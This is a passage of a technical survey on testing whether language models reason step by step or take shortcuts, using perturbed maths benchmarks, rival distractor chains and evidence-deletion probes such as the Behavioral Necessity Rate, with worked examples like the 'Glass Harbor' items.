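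Each template lists the names and numbers that can change and the conditions they must meet, such as giving a whole-number answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values gave the original answer, read ten random versions of each problem, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. The models reasoned in writing but were scored only on the final number.

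Most models did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%) and o1-mini improved slightly (93.0% to 94.5%). Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. From this and other tests, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

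That conclusion goes further than the drops allow. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, taking into account that the 50 versions of a problem are not independent of each other. Only eight models had a statistically significant drop. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and for four of the eight, the drop was no longer significant once they allowed for this. (Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged that their own results would not be significant under a different test that critics preferred.)

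The remaining failures had more than one cause. The drop for Phi-2 disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that it could set up the problems but not always calculate the answers. For a small Gemma model, the drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities before solving the problem. Długosz and colleagues found just two models whose drops they could explain only by patterns learned in training. All their models were older and had under 30 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about leading models. Arithmetic may also matter less for newer models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that on these problems a model calculated reliably in its written reasoning, and that solving them through code was the method least robust to new names and numbers. *Learning Stratified Policies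 for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still presents the GSM-Symbolic drops as a sign of memorisation.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer, for instance by adding a third price to the phone call and then a discount. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell to 68.1% with one extra clause and 41.8% with two. A solver that makes an occasional mistake at each step will also do worse when there are more steps, so this drop doesn't show that Gemma had memorised the shorter problems. The stronger o1-preview scored 95.4% with one extra clause and 94.0% with two, slightly above its 92.7% on the ordinary versions.

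The best-known edit in GSM-Symbolic adds a clause that should not change the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems like this, o1-preview scored 77.4% and GPT-4o 63.1%. Because the right answer stays the same, this is not a contrast set in the sense of Gardner and colleagues. A wrong answer shows that the model used something it should have ignored, but not that it skipped a step. Some of the other added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well think the donation should affect the answer.

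Golsefid tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on edited versions of the same 100 problems. The stronger models did well despite rewording, typing errors and new formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context well, while GPT-4o-mini fell below 80% of its normal accuracy. All four did badly when the edit made the problem impossible, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the contradiction. Yet they reliably refused to answer when essential information was missing. Edits that should change the answer from a number to "this has no answer" can therefore expose failures that changing the numbers does not.

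### Edits that require a different method

A model can answer correctly after a problem's numbers change and still be applying a memorised method. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to detect this with 279 difficult competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, changing as little of the wording as possible. The original method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one. Both versions had a different answer from the original, and a second person checked each one. The researchers also reviewed every problem where o1-mini disagreed with the official answer.

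In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 consecutive ones, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 orders meet the condition and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

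Simple edits hardly affected the best models. O1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals and 95.0% after simple edits, but 78.5% after hard ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 92.5%, 91.0% and 78.1% on the same three sets. MetaMath-13B, an older open model, is a clear case of memorisation. After simple edits, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the public training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set.

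The drop after hard edits is more difficult to interpret, because those problems require more advanced mathematics by design. A capable solver with no memory of the originals would probably lose points too. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and judged that memorisation caused about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The samples are small, and the judgements relied on the models' written solutions. If a model gives only an answer, the most useful sign of memorisation is a wrong answer that would have been right for the original problem, such as 1/12.

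### Changing the rules of the task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the input the same and changed the rules. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, it is 100. Both sums are done by adding each column and carrying, so a model that has learned this procedure should get both right, while one that has memorised sums will fail in base 9. Their other ten "counterfactual tasks" included a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

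A model might also fail because it didn't understand the new rule, so they added a simpler question about the rule itself, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. If the model gets this right but the addition wrong, it is less likely to have misunderstood the rule.

GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 did worse on nearly all the altered tasks, and in arithmetic the accuracy of some fell from almost perfect to almost zero. The models usually still beat random guessing, and they did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models were partly reasoning and partly reciting. They acknowledged that they could not make the original and altered tasks exactly equal in difficulty. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10.

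Later models have improved on some such tasks but not all. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect at working out what a program would do after a stated change. They got less than half right when they first had to infer something hidden from what the program had actually done, and then work out what would have happened otherwise. That inference adds a step, so the gap doesn't mean that the models had memorised the easier problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives more direct examples of recall, in which fine-tuned models ignored an altered premise and relied on what they had learned in training.

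*ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng et al., 2024) applied the idea to multi-step questions about everyday knowledge. One question asks where someone leaving the planet ends up first, with "outer space" and "orbit" among the choices. The deliberately absurd text states that outer space is part of a watch and the watch appears near the planet, while orbit is part of a story and the story does *not* appear near the planet. Moving the "not" from the story to the watch changes the right answer from "outer space" to "orbit", regardless of any facts about space the model learned in training. Every choice has its own chain of statements, so a model can't find the answer by picking the only choice the text mentions. A program builds the chains and controls how many hops they have. Models from 2024 fell to random guessing after a moderate increase in complexity, although longer chains are also harder for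 a model that follows every step.

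## Adding a rival chain of facts that leads to a wrong answer

ACCORD's texts contain a chain of statements for every answer choice. For a question without choices, an evaluator can do something similar by adding a distractor chain, a complete but wrong chain of facts that runs parallel to the right one and ends in a different answer. Unlike the edits in a contrast set, the added chain does not change the right answer, but it may change the answer that a shortcut produces.

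### Why the added facts should form a chain

An evaluator could add a sentence saying that *Glass Harbor* opened on a rainy evening. Like the small kiwis in GSM-Symbolic, this detail might reveal that a model uses irrelevant information. But a model that returns the only city in the text would still answer "Lindholm", because the new sentence contains no other city.

"Ivo Ferrand was born in Tarn" does offer one. Even so, nothing in the text says that Ferrand directed anything, so a model can dismiss Ferrand without checking which film the question is about. It only has to return the birthplace of whoever directed a film. Giving Ferrand a film of a similar name removes that option:

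1. Mara Voss directed *Glass Harbor*.
2. Mara Voss was born in Lindholm.
3. Ivo Ferrand directed *Glass Orchard*.
4. Ivo Ferrand was born in Tarn.

A model that looks for a city, or for a director's birthplace, now finds two and can only guess. The same is true of a model that matches only the word "Glass" in the title.

Other shortcuts depend on the order of the sentences. A model that returns the first city is right when Ferrand's facts come last, but wrong when they come first. A model that finds the full title and returns the next city is right in both orders. It fails only when the chains are interleaved, with Ferrand's birthplace between Facts 1 and 2. The order should therefore vary from item to item.

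One kind of matching on the title works whatever order the sentences are in. A model that starts from the sentence naming *Glass Harbor* and follows the shared words to a birthplace will still answer "Lindholm". It would also pass the contrast set.

### TeaBReaC's three rules

For TeaBReaC, Trivedi and colleagues turned the idea into rules that a program can enforce. In their example, the question is how many touchdowns Edward threw in the first quarter. The intended solution finds Edward's touchdowns, keeps those from the first quarter and counts them. The text gives each touchdown a made-up three-letter name. Edward threw ABC, DXE, FGH and PQR, and the touchdowns in the first quarter were ABC, DXE, MNF and IOU. Only ABC and DXE are in both groups, so the answer is 2. The text has to satisfy three rules:

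1. **A later step cannot be answered without the earlier one.** Some first-quarter touchdowns must belong to other players. A model that ignores Edward and counts every touchdown in the first quarter gets 4.
2. **No step may leave its input unchanged.** Some of Edward's touchdowns must come from other quarters. A model that ignores the quarter also gets 4.
3. **The same text must give a different answer to a minimally different question.** The text also says enough to work out how many touchdowns Tom threw in the second quarter, which is 1.

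For a step that filters a list, the first two rules mean that the result, *E* ∩ *Q*, must be smaller than both *E* and *Q*, where *E* is the list from the previous step and *Q* is everything in the text that meets the new condition.

The rule about a different question is needed because a text could satisfy the other two rules and still support only one complete calculation, which a model could carry out without reading the question. Tom's touchdowns give the model a second calculation to choose from. For *Glass Harbor*, the corresponding question is where the director of *Glass Orchard* was born. Asking both questions about the same four sentences is an easy extra test, since a model that ignores the title will name the same city twice.

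To write the distractor chain, the program goes through the steps again and swaps names, dates or numbers for others of the same type, such as Tom for Edward and "2nd" for "1st". If a step has no name, date or number, the program takes a similar predicate (the phrase that says what to look up) from another question, so "yards of rushing touchdowns" might become "yards of passing touchdowns". The program chooses this predicate at random from the 30 of the right type that share the most words with the original, up to a limit of 75%. It rejects the item if both chains give the same final answer, and otherwise shuffles the facts.

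Sometimes the program also changes the names in the question, so that Tom's chain leads to the right answer in another item. This makes it harder for a model to learn which facts are distractors.

### From rival endings to rival chains

Earlier tests added only the last part of a rival chain. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, examined 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found that 26 had a shortcut past the first hop. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The intended route is to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then find his award, "World's Best Goalkeeper". But the text mentions only one IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the award by matching words from the question, without identifying the father.

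Jiang and Bansal copied the paragraph containing the answer, changed the award to "World's Best Defender", and replaced the name that linked the paragraph to the first hop with a random title. The copy still matched the end of the question but was about someone unconnected to Kasper Schmeichel. To prevent models from detecting the copy by its unfamiliar title, they added another document containing the same title. In the *Glass Harbor* text, the equivalent would be adding Ferrand's birthplace but no film by Ferrand.

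With four of these copies in the text, their baseline model's exact-match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. They didn't use F1, which would give "World's Best Defender" partial credit. A version of the baseline that had also learned to mark the supporting sentences fell less, from 43.1% to 34.0%. Training on altered texts raised the original baseline's score back to 37.7%. Adding copies could not make some questions require several steps. For example, one question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence names the film and its producers and says it was her debut.

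Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to prevent shortcuts when building the questions. They explained the aim with a simple calculation. If a model gets each of *k* steps right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it answers the whole question with probability at most *p*^*k*. A model that skips to the last step succeeds with some probability *r*, no matter how many steps came before. The benchmark rewards taking every step only if

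*r* < *p*^*k*.

With *p* = 0.9 and four hops, *p*^*k* is about 0.66. One equally convincing rival ending limits a guessing model to *r* = 0.5, which is below 0.66. But if *p* is 0.8, *p*^*k* is only about 0.41, so the test needs two rivals, which lower *r* to 0.33.

To find questions that met this aim, they took pairs of one-step questions in which the answer to one appears in the other. They then removed that answer and tested whether a trained model *M* could do without it. For steps *q*₁ and *q*₂ with answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, and a text *C*, the condition is

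*M*(*q*₂ without *a*₁, *C*) ≠ *a*₂, and *M*(*q*ᵢ, no text) ≠ *a*ᵢ for each step.

For *Glass Harbor*, the model would see the text and the question "In which city was ___ born?" If it still answered "Lindholm", the pair would be unsuitable. In practice, only the opening question of each pair got the no-text check. About three quarters of the opening questions passed, but only 26.5% of the questions that followed them did.

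Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs. A search program chose the distractors by searching for the wording of all the steps without the intermediate answers. For the *Glass Harbor* question, the search would therefore favour paragraphs about other directors and other people's birthplaces. This often produces a rival chain, as Trivedi and colleagues later noted in the TeaBReaC paper, but doesn't guarantee one that differs minimally from the right chain. A model that could read only one paragraph scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier benchmarks. MuSiQue is still used to test direct answers. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models answer 2,417 of its questions from the paragraphs without splitting the questions into sub-questions.

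Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that rival endings no longer lowered the scores of the language models they tested. On 2,000 of Jiang and Bansal's altered items, Llama-2-70B scored 54.6 F1, against 53.9 on the originals. Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0, and Llama-2-13B rose slightly. Bhuiya and colleagues pointed out that the added paragraphs had no explicit link to anything else in the text.

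Bhuiya and colleagues built complete rival chains of facts, each leading to a wrong answer. One HotpotQA question asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. The correct answer is 3,677. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs, one placing the team's playoff games at the invented Maple Leaf Arena and the other giving that arena 4,500 seats.

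This time every model did worse. GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1, Llama-2-70B from 67.7 to 53.2, and Mixtral from 68.1 to 48.4. GPT-4, tested on 250 examples, dropped less, from 87.1 to 79.9 with one fake chain (two paragraphs) and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four fake paragraphs. The language models wrote out sub-questions before answering, so the drops could differ for a model that answers directly. The Llama and Mixtral models had looked robust when the distractors didn't form a chain, so a stable score on one kind of distractor can establish little about a model's robustness.

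### A rival at every hop

CRiT-QA, the benchmark in which Yun and colleagues replaced MuSiQue's facts with fictional ones, also adds rival chains. A question with *N* hops gets *N* rival chains, each leaving the right chain at a different hop. A language model invents wrong entities of the same type as the right ones and changes the relation between them. For *Glass Harbor*, a chain that diverges at the first hop might be that Ivo Ferrand *produced* the film and grew up in Tarn. One that diverges at the second hop might include the fact that Mara Voss *studied* in Carrow.

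These chains hinder a model that matches on the film's title, because two people are now connected with *Glass Harbor* and two cities with Voss. But if only the right chain uses the word "born", a model can search for that word and ignore the film. The *Glass Orchard* chain prevents this, so it makes sense to use both kinds of chain.

Yun and colleagues tested ten models, the newest of them from 2025. The three highest exact-match scores were 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (compared with 59.1% on the original MuSiQue questions), 40.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (compared with 54.9%), and 39.6% for GPT-4o (compared with 47.7%). The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.3%, compared with 35.0% on the original questions.

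Most of that difference may come from the fictional facts rather than the rival chains. When Yun and colleagues made the changes one at a time, the fictional facts lowered Qwen's score by 10.2 points and the rival chains lowered it by another 5.5. The fictional facts lowered Gemini's score by 8.2 points. The rival chains lowered it by another 6.6 or 3.1 points, depending on which of the paper's two scores for Gemini on the full benchmark (44.3% and 47.7%) is right. An evaluator who uses CRiT-QA to test for skipped hops should therefore compare the versions with and without the rival chains, rather than compare CRiT-QA with MuSiQue.

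Scores also fell as questions got longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 43.5% on two-hop questions to 31.1% on four-hop ones. But a four-hop question has four rival chains instead of two, as well as two more steps to get wrong, and the scores can't separate these causes. (Tao and colleagues also included competing paths in REALHOP, and used evidence deletion to audit benchmarks of this kind.)

### Reading the wrong answers

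The evaluator knows where each chain leads, so they can learn more than usual from a wrong answer. The table lists the likely faults for the four-sentence *Glass Harbor* text.

| Answer | Likely fault | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Tarn" | The model followed the wrong film, or picked a city without using either film | Add the birthplace of someone who directed nothing. If that city also comes up as an answer, the model is probably picking by type |
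| "Mara Voss" | The model found the director and stopped, or misread what the question asks for | Ask where Mara Voss was born |
| "Ivo Ferrand" | The model confused the films and also stopped early | Ask who directed *Glass Harbor* |
| A city not in the text | The model guessed or relied on something from training | Ask the question without the text |
| "The text doesn't say" | The model failed to link the facts, or took the two chains for a contradiction | Remove the rival chain and ask again |

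A pattern of errors over many items is more informative than one answer, since a model can make an isolated error for no systematic reason. If nearly every error is the endpoint of that item's rival chain, the model is probably failing to use the condition that separates the chains. If the errors vary, the problem may be the length of the text or the answer format.

Jiang and Bansal did a version of this analysis on the questions that their baseline answered correctly with the original text but not with the altered one. In 96.3% of these, the wrong answer included text from at least one added document. This is good evidence that the added documents caused the errors, but weaker evidence that the baseline had chosen the rival ending. The baseline predicted the start and end of its answer separately, and some answers began in one document and ended several documents later. Such an answer can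 include part of an added document without naming its false award.

The evaluator has to write the items so that ignoring different conditions leads to different wrong answers. In the touchdown example, a model that ignores Edward and one that ignores the quarter both answer 4. If the first quarter had five touchdowns and Edward still had four, the evaluator could tell from the wrong answer which condition the model had ignored.

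### Are the items just harder?

A model that takes both hops may still confuse *Glass Harbor* with *Glass Orchard*. Jiang and Bansal took the drop in their baseline's score as a sign that it had been exploiting shortcuts, but such confusion would also lower the score. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator needs to know what else the added text changed.

Length is the easiest thing to control. Jiang and Bansal, like Bhuiya and colleagues, replaced existing distractors with their new paragraphs, so the number of paragraphs stayed the same. The fake paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote averaged 81 words, slightly fewer than the originals' 96. Yun and colleagues instead started with only the supporting paragraphs and added the rival chains, so some of the drop they attribute to the chains could come from the longer text.

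For *Glass Harbor*, an evaluator can keep Facts 1 and 2 and compare three additions of the same length:

- **Neutral text:** Ivo Ferrand repaired antique clocks. Ivo Ferrand was fond of chess.
- **Broken chain:** Ivo Ferrand directed *Glass Orchard*. Petra Lund was born in Tarn.
- **Complete chain:** Ivo Ferrand directed *Glass Orchard*. Ivo Ferrand was born in Tarn.

If accuracy is already low with the neutral text, the extra reading is the cause. A further drop with the broken chain suggests that the second city or the similar title also lowers accuracy. Only another drop with the complete chain shows that the link between the rival facts matters.

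Bhuiya and colleagues made a comparison close to the last of these, between items whose fake paragraphs formed a chain and items whose fake paragraphs came from different chains. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost. Longformer, an older kind of model, had been trained on HotpotQA.

| Model | Points lost with connected paragraphs | Points lost with unconnected paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
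| Llama-2-13B | 15 | 7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer | 18 | 23 |

The connection made a clear difference for Llama-2-13B and a small one for Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, but did not add to the drop for GPT-3.5 or Longformer. For most of these models, much of the drop came from plausible competing text, whether or not it formed a chain. Because the two columns come from different questions, small gaps between them are weak evidence of an effect.

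Human scores help show whether a benchmark has become harder for everyone. The MuSiQue researchers had the same group of people answer 125 questions from each of three benchmarks. People scored about 5 points lower on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultihopQA, an earlier benchmark (78.0 against 83.2 F1). The best score among the researchers' models was 30 points lower (49.8 against 79.8), with equal amounts of training data. Greater difficulty for people can explain only a small part of that gap.

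The evidence that people can handle the fake chains is less convincing. Bhuiya and colleagues gave 49 questions to five people, who saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options. They were right 70.6% of the time on average, or 84.6% when the researchers combined their answers. Bhuiya and colleagues concluded that the fake chains were not a problem for people. But nobody answered the same questions without the fake chains, so the study can't show how many of the mistakes they caused.

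Having a person read the items is also the best way to make sure that each has only one valid answer. Jiang and Bansal read 50 of their altered items and found none in which the false answer contradicted the right one. Bhuiya and colleagues found no contradictions in 100 items where they had changed a name. In the 132 items where they had changed an ordinary word, they found 13, which they discarded. Even an item without a contradiction can be unclear. Hockey teams usually play some of their playoff games at home, so a careful reader could wonder whether Maple Leaf Arena was also a home arena for the Maineiacs. Changing the team instead of the type of game would have avoided the doubt.

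## Deleting the evidence for one step at a time

Unlike contrast sets and distractor chains, evidence deletion removes some of the information the model needs to answer the question. If the model relies on a step, removing the evidence for that step should stop it from answering correctly.

The evaluator keeps the question the same and deletes the evidence for one step, then restores it and deletes the evidence for the next. A two-hop question takes three calls to the model, one with the full text and one for each deletion. This method works on a black-box model, and the evaluator doesn't have to work out a new correct answer. It is hard to interpret the result when the model still gives its original answer after a deletion.

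### Combining two partial views

Trivedi and colleagues turned the idea into a formal condition in their 2020 paper on disconnected reasoning. One of their examples asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. The reader should find the year, 1947, and then the country that became independent that year, India. But if the text mentions only one country's independence, a model can find the answer without knowing when the Cold War started.

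We split the supporting facts into two non-empty groups that do not overlap, and the model answers the question twice, each time with a different group deleted from the text. The model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning if, for at least one such split, a trivial combination of its two outputs gives the right result. Neither version of the text contains all the supporting facts, so the model cannot have linked them all.

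For answers, the trivial combination keeps whichever of the two the model gave with more confidence. When the task is to identify supporting facts, it pools the two sets of facts the model picked. Suppose the model answers "Lindholm" with a confidence of 0.8 when it sees only Fact 2, and "Mara Voss" with 0.3 when it sees only Fact 1. The rule keeps "Lindholm", and the condition holds.

Two supporting facts allow one split, three allow three and four allow seven. In general, *n* facts allow 2^(*n*−1) − 1 splits. The evaluator has to try them all because a model might link two of three facts and find the third separately. Only the split that isolates the third fact would reveal this.

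The probe built on this condition estimates how much of a model's score disconnected reasoning could produce. For each question, it takes the best combined score from any split or the model's score with the full text, whichever is lower. It then averages these scores over all questions.

In 2020, XLNet, a language model from the previous year, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but the probe attributed only 17.5 of those points to linking facts. A much simpler baseline had earned about as many points that way. On a stricter measure that also required the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from linking facts. Most of the apparent progress in multi-step reasoning therefore came from getting better at answering without it.

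The 17.5 points estimate how much of its score XLNet could not have earned from partial views. That is a little different from what it did with the full text, since a model may behave differently when a paragraph is missing. Trivedi and colleagues tried to allow for this by training the models briefly on 1% or 5% of the probe's items, and the results hardly changed. They also ran the probe on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. As expected, the probe classed nearly all of that version's score as disconnected. The probe still wrongly penalises a model that already knows the missing fact and links it correctly to the others.

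The rule for combining answers also needs confidence scores, which a model that returns only an answer does not provide. An evaluator could instead count a question as disconnected whenever either view produces the right answer. This count is an upper limit on what the confidence rule would give, because that rule would sometimes choose the wrong answer when the other was right.

### Asking whether the evidence is complete

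A model that never links the facts may not detect when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues therefore built a second test, in which the model must also recognise incomplete evidence. They turned each HotpotQA question into three items. Two items each lack one supporting paragraph. The third keeps both but lacks an irrelevant paragraph, so that all three texts have the same number of paragraphs and the model can't use length as a clue.

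The model has to label each text as sufficient or insufficient and answer the question from the sufficient one. It gets its usual score for the answer if all three labels are right, and zero for the whole group if any label is wrong. A model that gives every text the same label therefore scores zero.

The XLNet version that read one paragraph at a time fell from 67.4 F1 on the original questions to 44.1 on the sufficiency test. The researchers also trained the ordinary XLNet on partial views to see how well it could score through disconnected reasoning. It reached 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the sufficiency test, so the new test was harder to cheat on but still allowed a lot of cheating.

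The researchers checked two other explanations for the lower scores. Grouping items might make any test harder, so they made three copies of each question, removed only irrelevant paragraphs, and required a correct answer to all three. Scores barely changed. The other possibility was that some texts labelled insufficient still contained the answer. Crowd workers found a substitute for a deleted paragraph in 2 of 115 questions. One of these questions asks whether Greg Costikyan and John Dolmayan had the same profession. Without the paragraph about Dolmayan, a reader can still learn that he played the drums from the paragraph about the band System of a Down. The researchers estimated that such substitutes would lower a person's exact-match score by about 6 points, while the models lost about 18.

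One version of MuSiQue handles substitutes more strictly. Trivedi and colleagues paired every question with an unanswerable twin by choosing one step and leaving out every paragraph that contained its answer. When one of them judged 50 items without seeing the labels, 45 judgements matched the labels. For *Glass Harbor*, this rule would remove too much. If the chosen step is finding the director, it removes every mention of Mara Voss, including the sentence about Lindholm. A model that only looks for a city then has none to return, so the deletion no longer reveals its shortcut.

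### When a model prefers to answer

An evaluator can run a sufficiency test on a black-box model by telling it to reply "not enough information" when the text falls short. The result will depend partly on how readily the model gives that reply. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) showed how strongly training affects this. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, four versions of each text, containing no useful evidence, some but not enough, just enough, or more than enough. After training only on the versions with enough evidence, the model never declined to answer when evidence was lacking. After training on all four versions, with a penalty for switching to an answer at the wrong point, it declined 93.4% of the time when evidence was lacking, and it started answering at exactly the right version for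 80.7% of questions. A different kind of refusal training made the model decline too often, so that it answered only 57.0% of the questions when it had just enough evidence.

Larger models also tend to answer questions that lack necessary information. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. Gu and colleagues also had a language model read the written reasoning of two open models to see whether they had detected the missing information. Even after training that rewarded abstention, one of them detected it in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. If a model returns only an answer, an evaluator can't tell whether it failed to detect the gap or detected it and answered anyway.

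The evaluator should also confirm that a deletion removes something the question needs. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, did this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. For every example, they counted the questions that needed a word found nowhere else in the puzzle. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is", and two questions need it. They then deleted the example with the highest count and, in a separate version of the puzzle, a random one.

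GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were told to write "N/A" when the puzzle no longer contained the answer, but they seldom did. Claude failed to answer 21 altered puzzles that it had answered in their original form. Ten of these were missing a random example and eleven were missing the example with the highest count, so its refusals did not depend on how badly the deletion damaged the puzzle. Gemini scored at least as well as before on altered versions of 21 puzzles that it had judged unsolvable.

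That last result is weaker than it looks. A puzzle's score averages over several questions, most of which the deletion didn't affect, so a steady score doesn't show that the model got the damaged question right. A good solver could also reconstruct a deleted word if its parts recur in other examples. And the model may already know some Pali. Majmudar and Filatova warn that the effect of a deletion is impossible to interpret when a model's prior knowledge overlaps with the task.

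### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

In REALHOP, Tao and colleagues measure how often deleting evidence turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Their Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) uses only the questions that the model answers correctly with the full text. Including the others would inflate the rate, because the model would probably get them wrong after a deletion too.

Let *I* be the set of questions answered correctly with the full text and *H*ᵢ the set of steps in question *i*. Let *D*ᵢₕ be 1 if the model still gives the right answer after losing the evidence for step *h*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

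BNR = (1/|*I*|) Σᵢ (1/|*H*ᵢ|) Σₕ (1 − *D*ᵢₕ),

where the outer sum runs over the questions in *I* and the inner one over the steps of each question. Suppose a model loses its answer after one of the two deletions for a two-hop question, and after three of the four for a four-hop question. The two questions score 0.5 and 0.75, so BNR is 62.5%. Pooling the six deletions would give 4/6, or 66.7%. Averaging within each question first keeps long questions from counting for more than short ones.

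Models sometimes change their answers for trivial reasons, and deleting any text might cause this. Tao and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they deleted about the same amount of irrelevant text. The control is not part of the formula, but it shows whether a model reacts to the loss of particular evidence or to deletion in general.

They used this method to audit five benchmarks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Two of the benchmarks already contain rival chains. FalseCoTQA adds false chains to questions from MuSiQue, and the other uses the HotpotQA questions to which Bhuiya and colleagues added fake paragraphs. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

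| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy after control deletion | Accuracy after deleting one step's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| HotpotQA with fake chains | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The control deletions did little harm, so the models did react to the loss of relevant evidence, but not often. On MuSiQue, which was designed to prevent disconnected reasoning, they kept their correct answers after nearly three in four deletions. Rival chains lowered that share, but the models still kept more than half of their correct answers.

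Small gaps between benchmarks mean little, because the questions differ and so does the amount of text deleted. Tao and colleagues removed a whole paragraph for MuSiQue, but only the marked sentences for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the rest of the paragraph may have contained useful hints. Their prompt also asked only for the answer and didn't mention that evidence might be missing. This would have encouraged guessing, and every correct guess lowers BNR.

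### How an answer survives

Sometimes the remaining text is enough to find the answer. Trivedi and colleagues discuss a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model could find the answer without the sentence about who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

Surviving answers may also come from memory. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), accuracy on MuSiQue fell almost to zero when the researchers removed all the documents. This need not conflict with the high survival rates in the REALHOP audit, because the two tests measure different things. With no documents, a model has only the question to prompt recall. After a single deletion, it still has the other paragraphs, which may name the bridge entity or the answer. The models also differed, and Kim and colleagues had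 found that GPT-5 could answer a quarter of their MuSiQue questions without any text. An evaluator should run both tests on the same model before deciding whether memory explains the surviving answers.

A rival chain can create a leak of its own. With the *Glass Orchard* chain present, the text reads:

1. Mara Voss directed *Glass Harbor*.
2. Mara Voss was born in Lindholm.
3. Ivo Ferrand directed *Glass Orchard*.
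4. Ivo Ferrand was born in Tarn.

Without Fact 1, the text doesn't identify the director of *Glass Harbor*. But there are only two people to choose from, and Ferrand already has a film. A sensible reader who had to answer would guess Voss and say "Lindholm". That guess happens to be right, though it isn't a valid deduction, since Ferrand could have directed both films. BNR would then count Fact 1 as unnecessary, even if the model had relied on it when it was there.

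Adding a third person with a birthplace and no film closes this leak. The table uses "Petra Lund was born in Carrow."

| Text | Answer the text supports | Answer by elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Facts 1 to 4 | Lindholm | Lindholm |
| Fact 1 deleted | None | Lindholm |
| Fact 2 deleted | None | None |
| Fact 1 deleted, Lund added | None | Lindholm or Carrow |

The sentence about Lund should also appear in the full text, so that Fact 1 is the only difference between the two versions. The control deletion should remove a neutral sentence, such as one about Ferrand liking chess. Although no step of the intended solution uses Fact 3, it would be a poor choice because deleting it changes who has a film.

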